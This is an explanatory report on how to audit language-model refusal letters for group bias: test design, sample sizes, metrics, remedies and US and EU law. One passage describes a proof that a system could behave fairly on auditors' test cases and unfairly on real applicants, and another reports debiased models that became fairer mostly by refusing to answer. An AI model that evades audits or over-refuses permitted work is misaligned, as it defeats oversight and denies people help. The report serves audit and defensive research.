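A lender could test this by randomly assigning refused applicants to receive either its current letter or a more specific one, then recording appeals, new applications and approvals. Nobody would get a worse letter than usual. If 10 percent of people appealed after the current letter and 12 percent after the more specific one, the lender would need about 3,800 people per letter for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Finding out whether the benefit differs between groups would take many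 more people.

A laboratory study would be cheaper, and could be modelled on *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* (2023), a study of recommendation systems. Participants saw three items, each normally explained with two positive and two negative points, and the researchers changed that balance for one item. A similar study could show people the same refusal with different reasons and ask what they would do next. Their answers would be weaker evidence than real appeals, but would help show which differences in wording are large enough to matter.

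## What would an audit have to measure?

An audit of explanations should establish whether people refused on the same facts get equally true, complete and usable letters, regardless of their group. For example, suppose a lender uses a scoring program to make decisions and a language model to write the refusal letters. The auditor has to create test letters, because the lender's real letters are not enough to answer the question, and check them against the actual reasons for each decision. Few of the experiments so far have done both.

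### Building the test letters

The auditor starts with a random sample of about 900 applications that the lender refused. For each one, the scoring program's record shows which facts counted against the applicant and by how much. The auditor has the model write several letters from the same file, decision and record, changing only the applicant's name or another sign of group membership.

A random sample may contain too few hard cases. Van den Bulck and colleagues recommend adding cases where a fact has a surprising effect or a refusal has no obvious reason, since those were the cases that smaller models misreported. The auditor should analyse these extra cases separately so that they don't distort the averages.

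An audit needs many names per group, because individual names have their own effects on the output. Suppose that the effect of a name on a letter's length varies within each group with a standard deviation of 10 words. With one name per group, this variation alone gives the estimated gap between groups a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14 words, however many letters the model writes. With 40 names per group, the standard error falls to 14/√40 = 2.2 words. An audit should vary both first names and surnames. *Bias in the Tails* used 40 first names per group but one surname for each race.

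The letters for each file then allow five kinds of comparison:

| Letters compared | What differs | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Same name, two runs | Nothing | Ordinary variation |
| Two names from the same group | The name | The effect of changing any name |
| Two names from different groups | The name and the group it suggests | The effect of the group, after allowing for the two baselines above |
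| Name shown and name withheld | Whether the model sees a name | The effect of disclosing it |
| True and swapped age or sex | One stated attribute | The effect of the label |

Suppose repeat runs differ by 12 words on average, runs with different names from the same group by 18, and runs with names from different groups by 19. Most of the 19-word difference is then ordinary variation. Changing the name adds 6 words to the average, and changing the group as well adds only 1 more. The withheld and swapped versions follow Van den Bulck and colleagues.

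The neighbourhood in a loan file, like the applicant's name, can signal group membership. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) varied the neighbourhood. They took 8,373 US mortgage applications that lenders had refused, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They gave each application to four small open models twice, once with the original area's figures and once with those of a mostly White area in the same region with a similar relative income. The models approved or denied the loan and, if they denied it, chose from nine standard reasons.

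The researchers compared the reasons only when a model denied both versions of an application, so each comparison involved the same applicant and decision. Mistral 7B denied the two versions at nearly the same rate. But for Hispanic areas in New York, it gave "Other" as a reason in 51.3 percent of these denials, compared with 7.7 percent when the same applications had a White area's figures. A lender whose files include an address or area statistics should therefore vary those too.

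The test also has to use the model version, prompt, file format and output limit that the lender uses for real letters. Agarwal and colleagues put every prompt in one chat format, which three of the models were not trained on, and they caution that deployed systems may behave differently. The lender should repeat the audit whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

### What makes one letter better than another

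In order of importance, an audit would have to measure whether the stated reasons are true and include the decisive ones, whether the applicant can act on the letter, and whether its tone and reading level suit the reader. A kind, readable letter with a false reason can lead the applicant to fix the wrong thing. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), an audit of credit explanations written by language models, argues that fluency makes an unfounded reason more persuasive than the correct one.

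US credit rules support putting truth and completeness first. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains that when a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons it discloses must relate only to factors the system scored and must include every principal reason.

Two fractions capture truth and completeness:

accuracy = true reasons stated / all reasons stated

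completeness = decisive reasons stated / all decisive reasons

A hypothetical lender refuses an applicant for two reasons, each sufficient by itself: debt payments above 40 percent of income, and three missed payments in the past year. The table shows scores for three letters the lender could send.

| Reasons in the letter | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| High debt payments, short job history | 1/2 | 1/2 |
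| High debt payments | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| High debt payments, missed payments | 2/2 | 2/2 |

An audit that counted reasons would rate the top and bottom letters equally, although job history played no part in the decision. More reasons can even be a bad sign, as in the New York comparison, where Mistral gave an average of 3.47 reasons with the Hispanic areas and 2.56 with the White ones, and many of the extra reasons were "Other". A model adapted for finance cited credit history in 52.6 percent of denials for Black areas in Georgia and 45.9 percent of denials for the matched White areas, although the prompts contained no information about credit history.

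These checks need a record of what drove the decision. If the language model also makes the decision, no such record exists. The auditor then has to change one fact at a time and see which changes alter the outcome, as Matton and colleagues did.

### Can the applicant act on it?

The letter that mentions only high debt payments is true, but an applicant who pays down the debt and reapplies will be refused for the missed payments. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tests for this failure. An explanation passes if changing only the facts it cites could reverse the decision.

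When a refusal has several sufficient grounds, the explanation must cite at least one fact from each. If the grounds are {debt payments} and {missed payments}, the explanation must cite both. If the grounds are {income, debt payments} and {income, loan size}, citing income alone could be enough because it belongs to both.

Arunkumar V applied the test to 20 models explaining refusals under seven sets of rules, including US rules on public housing, food assistance and student aid. In 17,859 cases, the refusal had more than one reason and the explanation fully stated at least one of them. In 37 percent of these cases, a person who acted on the explanation would still have been refused. The strongest commercial models passed the test in 92 to 99 percent of cases.

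A lender can run the same test by changing the cited facts in the file and rerunning the scoring program. An explanation can pass even if it cites the right fact without indicating how much that fact must change, or if it cites everything in the file. The auditor should therefore consider the result alongside accuracy and check whether the letter gives a target, such as "$1,600 a month". For facts beyond the applicant's control, such as a past bankruptcy, a useful letter includes when the fact will stop counting.

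### What simple text measures miss

Word counts, sentiment scores, reading grades and hedge lists are easy to compute and can flag letters for a closer look, but they don't measure a letter's quality. Each gives a misleading result for at least one sentence that could easily appear in a refusal.

| Measure | Sentence | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | "Thank you for your interest in our range of personal loans, which we are proud to offer to customers across the country." | It has 22 words and no reason |
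| VADER sentiment | "Thank you for applying, and best of luck with your plans." | It scores as positive but tells the applicant nothing |
| Reading grade | "Your file is too thin for our prime book." | It scores as very easy but is full of jargon |
| Hedge list | "You may appeal by 30 June." | "May" counts as a hedge, but the sentence grants a definite right |

By comparison, "Your debt payments are above our limit of $1,600 a month" gives a reason in 11 words.

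The Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 times the words per sentence, plus 11.8 times the syllables per word, minus 15.59. The "thin file" sentence has nine words of one syllable each, so its grade is 0.39 × 9 + 11.8 − 15.59 = −0.3, which is below the first year of school. But few people outside lending know that a thin file is a short credit history and a prime book is a set of loans to low-risk borrowers.

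Stating the reason for a decision can also lower a letter's sentiment score. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a word list that counted "risk" as negative. In the German loan data, the word appeared 2.4 times per explanation because the predicted outcome was "bad credit risk". If a model repeated that phrase more often for one group, that group's letters would score as colder even if the rest of the text were just as warm.

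Veldanda's hedge list includes "may" and "could", so a letter that uses these words to explain how to appeal can look less certain than one that doesn't mention appeals. The sentence "We have doubts about your income" expresses doubt but contains no phrase on the list.

### Blinding the people and models that rate the letters

An audit needs raters to judge tone and clarity, and they should not know which group a letter was written for. Harber's essay experiment showed that a rater's beliefs about the writer's race can affect the rating. The auditor should replace names and pronouns with neutral ones, shuffle the letters, and give each one to at least two raters.

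Other wording can still reveal the group. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's letters to non-white law-school applicants included a statement that race had played no role more often than its letters to white applicants did. Deleting such statements would remove part of what the audit should measure. It is better to ask the raters to guess each applicant's group after they finish scoring. If their guesses are better than chance, the blinding has partly failed, and the auditor should check whether the gap persists among letters where the raters could not identify the group.

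Language models can rate far more letters than people can, but using them requires the same precautions. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that an author's stated age influenced model judges but almost never appeared in their explanations. Gender labels had no systematic effect. The biases were stronger where the criteria were more open-ended, which is a reason to ask narrow questions such as "Does the letter give a deadline for appeals?" instead of "Which letter is better?"

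In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), model judges scored identical texts differently depending on the filename. Much of the effect varied with context, so a label's average effect could understate its influence on particular texts. Averaging scores across several judges and repeated runs removed some of the bias. The auditor should do the same and label every letter with a random code.

For factual checks, a model can list the reasons in a letter, and ordinary software can compare the list with the scoring record. Van den Bulck and colleagues did not show the correct answers to the model that extracted the reasons. They chose that model from a company whose models had written none of the explanations, because models tend to favour text from their own family.

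An audit that uses a model judge also depends on what the judge is asked. In Arunkumar V's study, when judges were asked whether the reasons were correct, they passed nearly every explanation, including those that a person could act on and still be refused. When a strong judge was asked whether acting on the explanation would work, it caught the failures.

People still need to check a sample from each group. Arunkumar V compared human labels for 200 explanations with the extracting model's labels. In 95 percent of cases, the two led to the same verdict on whether the advice could work. Such errors can hide part of a gap between groups. If a judge is right 95 percent of the time about both good and bad letters, and the true share of good letters is *p*, the measured share is 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.9p. A true gap of 10 points then appears as 9. If the judge makes more mistakes on one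 group's letters, it can also make a gap appear where none exists.

### Testing readers

The strongest test is whether readers understand the decision and can contest it when it is wrong; asking them whether they feel informed is not enough. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reports an experiment with 8,860 adults. Each participant saw five hypothetical credit applications with the decisions and one of four types of explanation. They had to accept or challenge each decision, and earned money for correct answers. Some decisions were wrong because of incorrect data or a flaw in the algorithm's logic.

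People who were told more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident judging its decisions, but their judgements were worse on average. The most effective explanation overall was a plain overview of the data available to the algorithm. It helped people notice flaws in the logic but made them worse at noticing incorrect data. The experiment shows that a fuller explanation can leave people less able to contest a decision, though it did not compare letters written for different groups.

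The lender's auditor could adapt this design. Each participant would receive a description of an applicant's true circumstances and one refusal letter, with the name removed. In some cases the lender's file would contain a mistake, such as an understated income. Participants would then answer four questions: why the lender refused the loan, what would change the decision, whether anything is wrong, and how to challenge it. The auditor would score the answers against the record.

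Random assignment allows two comparisons. If readers do worse with letters written for group B, those letters are worse. If readers from group B do worse than others with the same letters, the letters serve them less well, even if the model ignores names. An audit can detect this only if its participants resemble the lender's applicants, including those who read little English. Similarly, the last step of Popoola and Sheppard's six-step audit has people from the affected groups identify the main reason for a decision and explain how they would contest it.

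### Deciding what counts as a difference

The main result for each outcome should be a signed difference with a confidence interval, since absolute differences don't show which group is worse off. Suppose that in 6.5 percent of the 900 files only group A's letter includes the main reason, in 3.5 percent only group B's does, and in the rest either both letters include it or neither does. Group B is then worse off by 3 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 5.1 points.

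The auditor should look at extremes separately, because an average can hide rare but serious failures. One way is to count the letters in each group that contain no true reason. Another is to count unusually large changes in each direction, using a threshold taken from repeat runs, as in *Bias in the Tails*.

Testing four outcomes for each of five protected attributes requires 20 tests, so the auditor should name one main outcome in advance and correct the other results for the number of tests.

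A non-significant result does not show that the letters are equal, since the sample may be too small to detect a difference. The auditor should therefore set a margin for "no meaningful difference" before seeing the data. A margin of 15 words would lead to the following conclusions.

| 95% interval for B minus A | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| -4 to +8 words | No meaningful difference |
| +3 to +11 words | A real difference, but too small to matter by this standard |
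| -10 to +25 words | Inconclusive |
| +18 to +30 words | A meaningful difference |

Setting the margin requires a judgement about harm. A difference of fifteen words of pleasantries may not matter, but a 3-point gap in the share of refusal letters that give the main reason could matter a great deal to a lender that sends thousands of them.

### How many letters are enough?

An audit of length can start from Veldanda's figures. The average absolute gap was 29.89 words and Cohen's d was 0.457, so the standard deviation of the absolute gaps was 29.89/0.457 = 65.4 words. Squaring removes the sign, so the signed and absolute gaps have the same average square, 29.89² + 65.4² = 5,171. If the average signed gap is close to zero, the standard deviation of the signed gaps is about √5,171 = 72 words.

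For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true average gap of δ words at the 5 percent level, the number of pairs is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 72² / δ²

This gives about 180 pairs for a 15-word gap and about 1,600 for a 5-word gap, since a gap one-third as large requires nine times as many pairs. Each pair should come from a different file.

Showing that there is no meaningful difference takes more pairs. If the true gap is zero, the auditor needs about 240 pairs for an 80 percent chance that the whole 95 percent interval falls within 15 words of zero, and about 2,200 for a 5-word margin.

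These numbers depend on the model. Qwen3 produced about half of the total gap in Veldanda's study, so an audit of a more consistent model would need fewer pairs. A small pilot with the lender's own model would give a better estimate. Generating several letters per name also helps when files are scarce. If ordinary variation accounted for 4,000 of the 5,171 units of variance, averaging four letters under each name would cut that part to 1,000, and about 680 files would be enough to detect a 5-word gap. But the model would have to write about 5,400 letters instead of 3,200.

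Length is one of the least important outcomes, so it should not determine the size of the audit. Detecting the 3-point gap in the share of letters that give the main reason requires about 870 files for 80 percent power, if the two letters differ on this in 10 percent of files, so the lender's sample has about 900.

### Why real letters are not enough

Comparing the refusal letters a lender has already sent can be misleading, because refused applicants in different groups can have different records, especially if the lender's decisions are unfair. If the lender holds one group to a stricter standard, that group's refused applicants are stronger on average.

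A hypothetical lender has 100 weak, 100 middling and 100 strong applicants in each of two groups, A and B. It refuses only the weak applicants in group A, but both the weak and the middling ones in group B. A model that writes the refusal letters and ignores group membership lists four problems for a weak applicant and two for a middling one. A biased model lists one more problem for everyone in group B.

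| | Group A: weak | Group B: weak | Group B: middling | Group A average | Group B average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that ignores group | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Model biased against group B | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The fair model appears to treat the groups differently, while the biased one appears to treat them alike. Matching applicants with similar records would help for those with weak records, but not for those with middling records, because the lender refused no middling applicants in group A and so sent them no refusal letters to compare.

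Popoola and Sheppard argue more generally that observational data can't measure explanation fairness without further assumptions. Explanation fairness concerns what a person's explanation would be if their group were different and the relevant facts were the same, but real records show each person in only one group. An auditor can assume that matched people are alike in every other way that affects the explanation, or rely on a correct account of what causes what in the data. An auditor can instead construct pairs, as a name-swap test does, but the result shows the effect of the name, which may differ from the effect of everything else that group membership involves.

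They also argue that methods such as SHAP can't certify fairness if they have access only to a model's inputs and outputs. In their proof, a system behaves fairly on the auditor's test cases and unfairly on everyone else, so the auditor would collect the same explanations that a fair system would produce. This assumes that the auditor can't inspect the system and that the system can treat test cases differently from real ones. The proof shows that a system could evade an audit this way, but it doesn't show that many systems do.

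The lender can make such evasion harder by mixing test files into its ordinary traffic, in the usual format, and confirming that it is using the audited version. Auditors who examine letters also have an advantage over those who rely on SHAP, because the letter is exactly what the applicant receives, not an approximation of another model.

Real letters are still useful for checking truth, because the auditor can compare each one with its own scoring record. GPT-4o-mini misreported the effect of limited work experience, which was more common among women. Name swaps would miss this problem, because changing the name or sex on a file would leave the error in both versions. Comparing how often real women and real men received false letters would reveal the difference.

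## What reduces the differences?

The best-supported remedy so far is to use an accurate language model and withhold protected attributes from it. The one study that tested this combination found no significant gaps remaining between groups. There is much weaker evidence that telling a model to explain fairly helps. Special training has slowed the growth of group differences but not prevented it. None of the main experiments checked whether a remedy helped the people who receive the explanations.

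### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to add an instruction at the start of the prompt. Veldanda tried two such instructions on the models with the largest gaps, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B. One was to ignore personal characteristics and reason only from objective facts. The other was to give equally detailed and respectful explanations whatever the person's background.

Six of the 32 comparisons with the original prompts showed a significant reduction. Four of the six were for EFP, which measures how much an explanation changes when the prompt states the opposite decision.

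| Average gap | No instruction | "Ignore characteristics" | "Explain equally" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, EFP | 0.344 | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| Qwen3, EFP | 0.128 | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| GPT-OSS, number of reasons | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

The EFP gaps fell by 78 to 95 percent, but this doesn't show that the explanations improved. If EFP averages 0.30 for group A and 0.10 for group B, an instruction could close the gap by raising group B's score to 0.30, so that both groups' explanations vary with the decision. It could also close the gap by lowering both scores to 0.02, so that the model writes almost the same generic text whether the lender approves or refuses. Veldanda acknowledges this ambiguity and calls for human evaluation. Reporting each group's average EFP with and without the instruction would also help.

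Neither instruction significantly reduced the gaps in length, sentiment, hedging, reading grade, word variety or domain terms. Qwen3's average length gap rose from 74 to 101 words when the model was instructed to ignore personal characteristics. Veldanda describes this rise as not significant, but the test was only for reductions and could not have shown a significant increase.

These null results are hard to interpret because the absolute differences include so much ordinary variation. Suppose a model writes an average of 10 fewer words about group B, and the signed difference varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 40 words. If the differences are normally distributed, the average absolute difference is 32.9 words. An instruction that completely removed the ten-word disadvantage would reduce that average only to 31.9. With 80 pairs per condition, the standard error of this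 one-word change is about 3.8 words, so the experiment would almost certainly fail to detect that the instruction had worked.

Veldanda hypothesizes that the gaps in style come from training and that only further training will close them. The results are equally consistent with most of the measured gap being ordinary variation, and there is no reason to expect an instruction about fairness to reduce such variation.

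Other evidence suggests that instructions are not enough to remove the differences. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two models were instructed not to penalise grammar, spelling or informal language, but writing style still significantly affected the grades they gave. The instruction might still have reduced the bias, and the result concerns grades rather than explanations.

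### Withholding attributes and choosing a more accurate model

Van den Bulck and colleagues compared explanations that five models wrote with and without access to people's protected attributes. The table shows the number of significant differences between groups in each case.

| Models | Attributes disclosed | Attributes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 | 3 in coverage, 1 in tone | None |
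| Mistral Large, Ministral 14B and GPT-4o-mini | 4 in accuracy, 2 in coverage | 4 in accuracy, 2 in coverage |

For the two most accurate models, withholding the attributes removed every significant gap. Claude's three coverage gaps all came from its statement that race and gender played no role in the decision. Without the attributes, the share of non-white applicants whose explanation included this statement fell from 38 to 8 percent.

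For the three cheaper models, withholding the attributes didn't reduce the number of gaps, because their false reasons depended on other facts that remained in the file. GPT-4o-mini no longer mentioned health unequally, but it mentioned more additional facts for older loan applicants, probably because they had longer employment and credit histories. Withholding the attributes also made some of its explanations less accurate. For women in the Saudi employment data, the share of facts it stated correctly fell from 95.6 to 84.2 percent.

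A more accurate model removes the gaps in accuracy but not those in coverage and tone, which need a separate change. Even with both changes, smaller gaps may remain, because the study had only 100 people per dataset and could have missed them.

Van den Bulck and colleagues worry that institutions with less money will give people less faithful explanations. But at the prices they list, a thousand letters would cost only about $5.60 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $0.26 with GPT-4o-mini, if each took a 2,000-token prompt and ran to 350 tokens. Privacy may be a bigger concern for a lender. The most accurate models in the study were available only from outside companies, so a lender using one would have to send applicants' files to its provider. The lender could run a smaller model on its own computers, but the smaller models made more errors.

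### When withholding fails or goes too far

Deleting the "sex" field leaves many other clues to a person's sex, such as pronouns or the name of a women's college. In the essay experiment by Du and colleagues, even the three models that ignored the essay writer's stated gender responded to gendered words in the essays, though some of that response may just be the models quoting the text.

A lender can replace names and pronouns before giving the file to the model and restore them in the finished letter. But it can't remove every fact associated with a group, because some of those facts are the reasons for the decision. In the Saudi data, limited work experience is one such fact, and an explanation that left it out would be incomplete.

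Sometimes a protected attribute belongs in the explanation. If a health-screening programme turns down a 45-year-old because it starts at 50, the letter has to mention age. Van den Bulck and colleagues also point to medical cases in which age or sex may be necessary for a meaningful explanation. A sensible rule would be to give the model a protected attribute only when the record lists it as a reason for the decision.

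### Fixed sentences and separate steps

A lender can assemble its decision letters from fixed sentences instead of having a language model write them. It could approve one sentence for each possible reason, such as "You pay $1,800 a month on your debts, and our limit for your income is $1,600." Ordinary software would then use the scoring record to choose the sentences and fill in the numbers. Two people with the same record would get the same letter, whatever their names.

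Fixed sentences reduce the differences only if the software also chooses the reasons. In the mortgage experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the models gave unequal reasons even though they had to pick from a fixed list. Fixed sentences also can't correct errors in the scoring record or the SHAP values.

A fixed sentence can't explain an unusual combination of facts or answer a follow-up question, and some readers may not understand it. Offering every applicant a choice of plain, technical and translated versions would help without anyone having to guess what each applicant needs. Fixed sentences make explanations equal by design, but measuring how much usefulness is lost would take an experiment with readers.

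A less drastic option is to separate facts from evaluation. Nghiem and colleagues, in *Bias in the Tails*, propose extracting the facts in one step and writing the assessment in another, with limits on its style. They did not test this, and their data suggest it would not stop names from affecting the wording. They measured how many words two versions of a sentence shared when the name changed and when the model was simply run again. In Llama's last factual sentence, changing the name reduced the overlap by 5.7 percentage points more than a repeat run did. In its evaluative sentence, the difference was 5.6 points. Separation would mainly help the lender check the facts automatically and monitor the assessment more closely.

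Models can also appear fairer by saying less. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) reports nine variants of a method for reducing bias, each tested on 50 open-ended outputs. The original model scored 0.96 for harm on a scale from 0 to 6. Six variants reduced this to between 0.04 and 0.24, but they scored at least 1.42 out of 2 for refusing to answer, compared with 0.10 for the original, and their answers were much less specific. The other three stayed fairly specific but reduced harm only to between 0.76 and 0.88. The outputs were not explanations of decisions, but a lender that measured only the gap between groups could similarly reduce it by making its explanations less informative, without noticing that it had done so.

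### Rewriting finished text

Software can also edit an explanation after the model has written it. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (Islam, 2026) tested this on pairs of climate messages written for men and women or for different age groups. One model proposed edits, a second decided which to accept, and a third rated how differently the two messages were framed. The edits reduced the average rating by only about 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 3.

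Even these small gains came with a risk of changing the meaning. One method edited 37 percent of the gender pairs, and an automatic check flagged possible problems in 24 percent of all pairs. One accepted edit changed both the age group the message addressed and a substantive recommendation.

Reducing one measured gap can widen others. Islam tested a simple method that edited words related to agency, certainty and commands. It cut the average gap on a score for such language from 0.73 to 0.31 in the gender pairs. But in ratings by two independent models, the overall difference between the messages grew by about 0.05 and 0.06 points after editing. A lender that edited letters only to equalise hedging could make them differ more in warmth.

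### Repeating runs to find fragile cases

Nghiem and colleagues suggest running the same prompt twice and sending unstable cases to a person. This method needs no information about anyone's group. In their résumé study, repeat runs flagged roughly three-quarters of the sets with a large gap between names.

Rerunning one name per set would probably catch far fewer of the sets with large gaps between names than the three-quarters caught by rerunning all eight. Only 5 percent of repeat runs counted as unstable and about 20 percent of sets were flagged, so an average flagged set had about two unstable names out of eight (0.05 × 8/0.20 = 2). If the sets with large gaps were typical of the flagged sets, rerunning one name once would catch only about a fifth of them. More repeats would catch more but cost more.

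Repeating a run also can't detect a consistent mistake. GPT-4o-mini misreported the effect of limited work experience almost every time, so two runs would usually contain the same false reason. The lender has to compare the letter with the scoring record to catch that error. The reviewer should make the same comparison when choosing between versions, because the one that sounds better could be false.

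### Training for even-handed answers

Some of the differences may arise during preference training. In one common method, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a small Qwen3 model, using pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's stated race or sex. The training made the model more helpful but also made its answers differ more between groups.

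The reward model helps to explain why. It gave identical answers about 0.24 points more, on average, when the prompt described someone as white or male. This constant preference doesn't affect the training, which compares only answers to the same prompt. However, answers written for white people gained 0.331 points when the researchers scored them under the white prompt instead of the black one, while answers written for Black people gained only 0.153. Half the difference between these gains is

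(0.331 − 0.153)/2 = 0.09

This is effectively a bonus for tailoring an answer to a person's race. The equivalent bonus for sex was 0.15.

Demir and colleagues tried four remedies. In one, they trained the model to assign similar probabilities to each next word under both prompts. The model then did well on tests with a fixed set of answers but much worse on open-ended questions. When asked how to reach a long-term savings goal, it gave a white person general financial advice but repeatedly directed a Black person to Black-led organisations.

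The most successful remedy compares the scores of two answers under the same prompt. For example, it changes the gendered words in an answer written for a man to refer to a woman, then compares the score of the changed answer with the score of one originally written for a woman. Training then discourages differences between the average scores. Three language models judged this method's answers the most even-handed, although their agreement was modest.

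All four remedies slowed the growth of group differences, but none prevented it. When the training also included questions for which race or sex should affect the answer, the best method kept its advantage in open-ended answers. But on a separate test of yes-or-no decisions, the gap between groups grew as large as it did with ordinary training.

These results make Veldanda's hypothesis about training more plausible, but they don't show that training caused the gaps in that experiment. Demir and colleagues used general requests rather than decision explanations, and their model had only 4 billion parameters.

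Even for this small model, each training run took about 30 hours on three high-memory graphics processors. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that such training also requires access to the model's weights, so a lender can't use it on a closed commercial model. It also warns that training a model to be harmless can make it refuse reasonable requests.

Training may narrow the gap between groups without improving the text for everyone. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) tested several ways to balance the quality of a model's output across groups. Only one consistently reduced the gaps, and it did so by redistributing errors between groups rather than improving the output for all of them. Before adopting a retrained model, a lender should therefore check the quality of each group's letters as well as the gap between groups.

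## Does the law require equally good explanations?

No US federal law or EU law expressly requires a lender to give equally good explanations to everyone it refuses. Laws that require explanations set a minimum for each person, regardless of what others receive. Discrimination laws prohibit certain differences in treatment, and some are broad enough to cover a refusal letter as well as the decision. No court appears to have decided whether it is discrimination to explain the same lawful refusal better to some people than to others.

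To see how the rules apply, take two more applicants to the hypothetical lender that limits debt payments to 40 percent of income. Ms Adams, who is White, and Ms Bello, who is Black, have identical finances. A scoring program refuses both, and a language model writes the letters:

- **Ms Adams:** "You pay $1,800 a month on your debts, and our limit for your income is $1,600. You can apply again once your payments are within that limit."
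- **Ms Bello:** "Excessive obligations in relation to income."

Both reasons are true, but only Ms Adams learns how much she has to change.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to specific reasons. The lender must either state them in the refusal or tell the applicant how to request them within 60 days. The reasons must be the principal ones for the decision, and citing "internal standards" or a low score isn't enough.

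Ms Bello's letter probably meets this standard, because its wording comes from a sample form published with the regulation. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but it doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. These rules don't require the lender to disclose the $1,600 limit.

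The letter would have broken the rule if it had given a false reason, such as a short job history that the scoring program never counted, even if every applicant had received the same false reason. A borrower who received a false reason could therefore complain about her own letter without proving anything about her group. This matters for errors like those that Van den Bulck and colleagues found, where models misreported facts that were more common in one group.

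The lender might have a defence, because Regulation B excuses inadvertent errors, including electronic ones, if the lender had procedures reasonably designed to avoid them. A lender that never checked its letters against the scoring record would struggle to show that it had such procedures.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023. It told lenders that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse vague or inaccurate reasons, and that choosing the closest reason on the sample form isn't enough if it wasn't the real one. The circulars interpret an existing duty, so even if the bureau withdrew them, lenders would still have to give specific and accurate reasons.

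### Is unequal help discrimination?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also bans discrimination in "any aspect of a credit transaction". Regulation B defines a credit transaction as every aspect of an applicant's dealings with a lender about an application, which covers a refusal letter.

The best support for Ms Bello comes from the interagency fair-lending examination procedures, which federal regulators issued in 2009 for staff who inspect banks. The procedures treat giving people different information or services because of race as discrimination. Under them, a lender has no duty to help applicants fix problems with their applications, but any help it offers must be free of discrimination. On this approach, the lender did not have to tell Ms Adams about the $1,600 limit, but once it did, it could not withhold the same help from Ms Bello because of her race.

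In one example in the procedures, two couples have adverse information on their credit reports. The lender discusses the report with the White couple, discovers a mistake and approves their loan, but refuses the minority couple without giving them a chance to discuss theirs. The unequal help changed the decision there, whereas Ms Bello would have been refused whatever her letter said. The procedures are also guidance for examiners and don't bind courts.

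Enforcement has not settled the question either. In a 2016 case against BancorpSouth, the CFPB and the Justice Department relied partly on Black and White testers who asked the bank about mortgages. The agencies alleged that an employee gave Black testers information that would have restricted them to smaller loans. The bank settled, so no court ruled on whether this was discrimination.

To prove disparate treatment, Ms Bello would have to show that the lender treated her differently because of her race. A second theory, disparate impact, covers neutral practices that put a group at an unjustified disadvantage. It would fit a model that ignored race but wrote vaguer letters about a type of file more common among Black applicants.

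Disparate impact has become much harder to use. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), in force since 21 July 2026, removed it from the regulation. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau had never before taken the position that the Act excludes such claims, and that most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out that courts may disagree with the bureau. Home-loan borrowers can also use the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 allows disparate-impact claims.

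The bureau is unlikely to take up Ms Bello's case itself. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A name-swap test is weaker evidence of intent, because it can show that the letters change with the name but not that anyone at the lender wanted them to.

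Ms Bello could still sue. The commentary on Regulation B has long treated disparate treatment as illegal whether or not the lender consciously intended to discriminate. It is unclear whether a court would apply this to a language model whose output changes with the applicant's name.

The 2026 rule also narrowed a separate ban on discouraging people from applying (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). That ban never fit this case well, since a terse letter doesn't suggest that the lender turns people away because of their race.

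### State rules

California has new rules for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions with little or no human involvement. From 1 January 2027, people can ask such a business for a plain-language explanation of the technology's logic and how it reached the result. The rules don't require equally good explanations for different groups. They also exclude much of a lender's data, because the state's privacy law exempts information that federal financial privacy law covers. Separate California employment rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring tools and require employers to keep relevant records for four years.

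Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, required companies to disclose the principal reasons for adverse decisions and let people correct their data and appeal. It also required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In 2025 lawmakers postponed its start to 30 June 2026 to allow time for changes, so the 2024 text may not reflect what companies must do now.

### Two articles of the EU's AI Act

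Article 13 of the AI Act concerns what the company that supplies an AI system must tell the organisation that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer. Researchers sometimes confuse this article with another part of the Act. Veldanda, for example, describes it as requiring high-risk systems to give justifications that let people understand and contest decisions.

*Article 13*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The system's instructions must include, "when appropriate", how well it performs for particular groups. That information could help a lender choose a model, but the article gives Ms Bello no right to an explanation.

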